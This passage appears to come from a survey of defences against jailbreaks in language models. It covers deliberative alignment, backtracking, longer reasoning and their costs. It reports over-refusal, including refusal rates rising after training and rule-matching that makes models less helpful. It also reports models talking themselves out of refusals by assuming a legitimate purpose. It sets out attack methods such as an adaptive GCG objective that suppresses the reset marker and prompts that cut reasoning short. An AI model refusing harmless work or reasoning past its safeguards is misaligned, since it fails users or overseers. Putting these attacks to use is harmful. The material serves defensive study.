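Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated over-refusal on XSTest, but it raised the Qwen model's refusal rate on the WJ-Eval prompts from 0.8% to 11.2%. Like Gemini after BCT, the model had apparently learned in part to refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks. General ability fell by a few points in every case.

### Reasoning about a written policy

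OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models, beginning with o1. The method teaches a model the text of a safety specification, which sets out what the model should and should not do:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it safety-related prompts together with the relevant part of the specification, and collect its reasoning and answers.
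3. Use a judge model that can read the specification to filter out poor examples.
4. Remove the specification from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same judge to provide rewards.

Step 4 resembles BCT. The model learns to write the same text without the specification as it wrote with it, so it can recall the rules when a user sends a request.

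OpenAI doesn't say whether the training prompts included jailbreaks, only that they were sorted by safety category, so deliberative alignment can't count as a method that needs no attack data. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at resisting StrongREJECT's jailbreaks and at answering XSTest's harmless questions. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi points out that those jailbreaks were designed against models that don't reason this way, and he expects new ones that target the reasoning.

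Later OpenAI models have remained vulnerable. Cao and colleagues prompted o4-mini to check requests against safety policies, and ready-made PAIR prompts still succeeded 25.2% of the time. The attacker that Shah and colleagues trained also succeeded on nearly all requests against GPT-OSS-20B when the model had no added defence. OpenAI changed much else between o1 and these models, so the results do not measure the effect of deliberative alignment alone.

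Rules may also be a poor guide to cases that nobody foresaw. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) found that models that referred to safety rules while answering were consistently less helpful and only sometimes safer. The paper attributes this to rule-matching, which makes a model less responsive to harmless requests and leaves it open to harmful ones that no rule covers. Training a model on its own reasoning about varied example cases reduced both harmful answers and over-refusal.

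### Taking back an unsafe answer

A check before the answer can't help if the model detects the harm only after it has started writing. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to write a reset marker when an answer becomes unsafe and then start again. The software deletes everything up to the marker before the user sees the answer, though the model can still read the deleted text while it writes the new answer.

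Training has two stages. In the first, the model reads a request x and an unsafe opening u, and learns to write the marker followed by a safe answer y. The loss is

−log p(reset, y | x, u) − log p(y | x)

The loss does not cover the words of the unsafe opening u, so the model never learns to write it. The second stage uses DPO to teach the model to prefer resetting over finishing an unsafe answer, and finishing a safe answer over resetting into an unsafe one.

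The second stage was essential, raising the rate at which the Llama 3 8B model reset on harmful requests from 0.2% to 49.9%. The share of unsafe answers to plain requests fell to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without resets. Zhang and colleagues used 1,367 pairs of safe and unsafe answers in training, and none of the attacks they tested.

Unlike BCT, backtracking directly trains the model to recover from a compliant opening. It worked especially well against prefilling:

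| Attack | Gemma 2 2B: no resets | Gemma 2 2B: backtracking | Llama 3 8B: no resets | Llama 3 8B: backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| GCG | 77.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| AutoDAN | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% |
| Adaptive GCG | 82.0% | 27.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% |

The adaptive attack searches for a suffix a that makes the model write a harmful text t without resetting. It reduces

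−log p(t | x, a) + Σ max(0, 5 + log p(reset | x, a, t before token i))

where the sum runs over the tokens of t. Each term in the sum is zero once the probability of a reset at that point is below e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. If the model writes t but resets later, the attack adds the new text to t and searches again, for up to an hour per request on one H100.

The attacker has to suppress the marker at every token, which makes long answers difficult to get. With random sampling, if the chance of a reset stayed at 0.7% per token, a 200-token answer would finish without a reset only about 26% of the time. When the model always picks the most likely token, as in most of these tests, a reset at that probability practically never happens.

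But these success rates are probably not the worst case. AutoDAN, which writes readable prompts and does nothing to prevent resets, succeeded more often than the adaptive attack on both models, and Zhang and colleagues did not test a version that also suppresses the marker. They write that all the models they tested are far from adequately robust, and suggest combining backtracking with adversarial training.

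Deleting a whole answer is wasteful if only one sentence is harmful. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) lets the model return to any earlier point and replace the unsafe part. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) simplifies this with two markers, one for the type of violation and one for how far to go back.

### Longer reasoning without adversarial training

If reasoning helps a model apply its safety rules, reasoning for longer might make it more robust without further training. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) by asking o1-preview and o1-mini to reason for longer. They did not adversarially train the models on the attacks or tasks they studied, although both models had already had safety training.

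Longer reasoning helped most on tasks with a clear right answer. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it output 42. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained hidden instructions. For a fixed attack strength, the attack's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In a few cases it rose first, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

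The results for jailbreaks were mixed. Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks and averaged the safety scores of the worst 10% of answers to each request. The average rose almost steadily with longer reasoning. But when another model could rewrite the requests freely and learn from its failures, it succeeded within a few attempts no matter how long the target model reasoned.

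Zaremba and colleagues attribute this failure to ambiguity. The attacker often removed the harmful purpose and asked for general information that OpenAI's policy allowed, but the StrongREJECT judge still counted the answer as harmful because it compared the answer with the original request. If they are right, the model followed its policy in those cases. An attacker may still get useful information this way, and longer reasoning doesn't settle what the policy should allow.

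Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They searched until they had 20 working prompts for each of five reasoning levels, then tried each prompt at the other levels.

| Measure | Shortest reasoning | Second level | Third level | Fourth level | Longest reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
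| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The longest reasoning roughly doubled the work per successful attack, but people still succeeded about once in every 23 attempts.

An attacker can also try to cut the reasoning short. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this, and o1-mini was much more vulnerable to it than o1-preview. They note that a developer could monitor for unusually short reasoning.

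*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that longer reasoning adds more robustness when the parts of an attacked input more closely resemble the training data. In its experiments, reasoning consistently helped more when the model was already robust, for example after adversarial training, and model size did not explain the difference. This suggests that longer reasoning works better as an addition to adversarial training than as a replacement for it.

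### Models that reason themselves into compliance

Reasoning can also lead a model away from a refusal. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that models trained on harmless data to reason about mathematics or programming began to reason their way around their safety training, even without an attacker. One strategy was to assume, without evidence, that the user had a legitimate purpose.

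Attackers can exploit the same weakness by imitating the model's safety reasoning or by prolonging its reasoning until it becomes less likely to refuse. Shah and colleagues cite such attacks as strong evidence that deliberative alignment's reliance on more reasoning is only partly working. Their ACT models, by contrast, usually refused even after reasoning in favor of complying.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes some of the unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base model. If so, better reasoning data alone may not remove it.

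Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, as long as attackers could not read the reasoning. When they could, robustness consistently fell as the reasoning grew longer. One possible explanation is that each extra step is another chance to reveal something harmful. If that chance were 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000.

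The fine-tuned version of Answer-Then-Check writes harmful drafts by design. A developer has to hide these drafts from users, which is impossible if attackers can run the model themselves. The reinforcement-learning version largely avoids this problem because its drafts are nearly always safe.

### Paying in training or on every answer

Running attacks during training requires extra computation only once, while a built-in check requires it for every answer, including harmless ones. Cao and colleagues found that the average length of Qwen2.5 7B's answers to mathematics problems rose from 550 to 911 tokens with the fine-tuned version of Answer-Then-Check. They also trained an adaptive version that skips the check for ordinary requests, by adding 1,000 examples of direct answers to the training data. Its answers averaged 600 tokens.

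Suppose a service answers a million harmless queries a day with this model. In the same test, 500 problems took 58 seconds on two H100 processors with the original model and 77 seconds with Answer-Then-Check. The difference is 0.076 GPU-seconds per answer, or 21 GPU-hours a day. R2D2's training run took 128 GPU-hours. CAT cost about a tenth as much as R2D2 by one price estimate, which suggests roughly 13 GPU-hours. The table shows when the added cost of answering would exceed each of these:

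| Version | Added GPU-hours per million queries | Queries to exceed R2D2's training | Queries to exceed CAT's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-Then-Check | 21 | 6.1 million | 630,000 |
| Adaptive version | 4.4 | 29 million | 3 million |

At a million queries a day, the standard version would therefore use more computation than CAT's training within a day, and more than R2D2's within a week. This calculation favours Answer-Then-Check because it leaves out the computation used to train it and treats all GPU-hours as equal, even though R2D2 ran on older, slower processors.

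Answer-Then-Check saves computation on jailbreaks because a short refusal replaces a long harmful answer. Qwen's time on a set of harmful requests fell from 177 seconds to 46. But if only 100 of the million daily queries were harmful, the service would save less than two GPU-minutes a day.

Backtracking adds very little delay to ordinary answers, because the trained models almost never reset on harmless requests. On harmful requests, users waited about a second longer for the first word, and the system produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Making the reset marker slightly less likely removed most of this delay with little loss of safety.

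Skipping the check on ordinary requests can make the model easier to jailbreak. As judged by Llama Guard, ready-made PAIR prompts succeeded 14.4% of the time against the adaptive version of Llama 3.1 8B and 10.2% of the time against the standard version. An attacker who knows about the adaptive version could also try to disguise a harmful request as an ordinary one so that the model skips the check.
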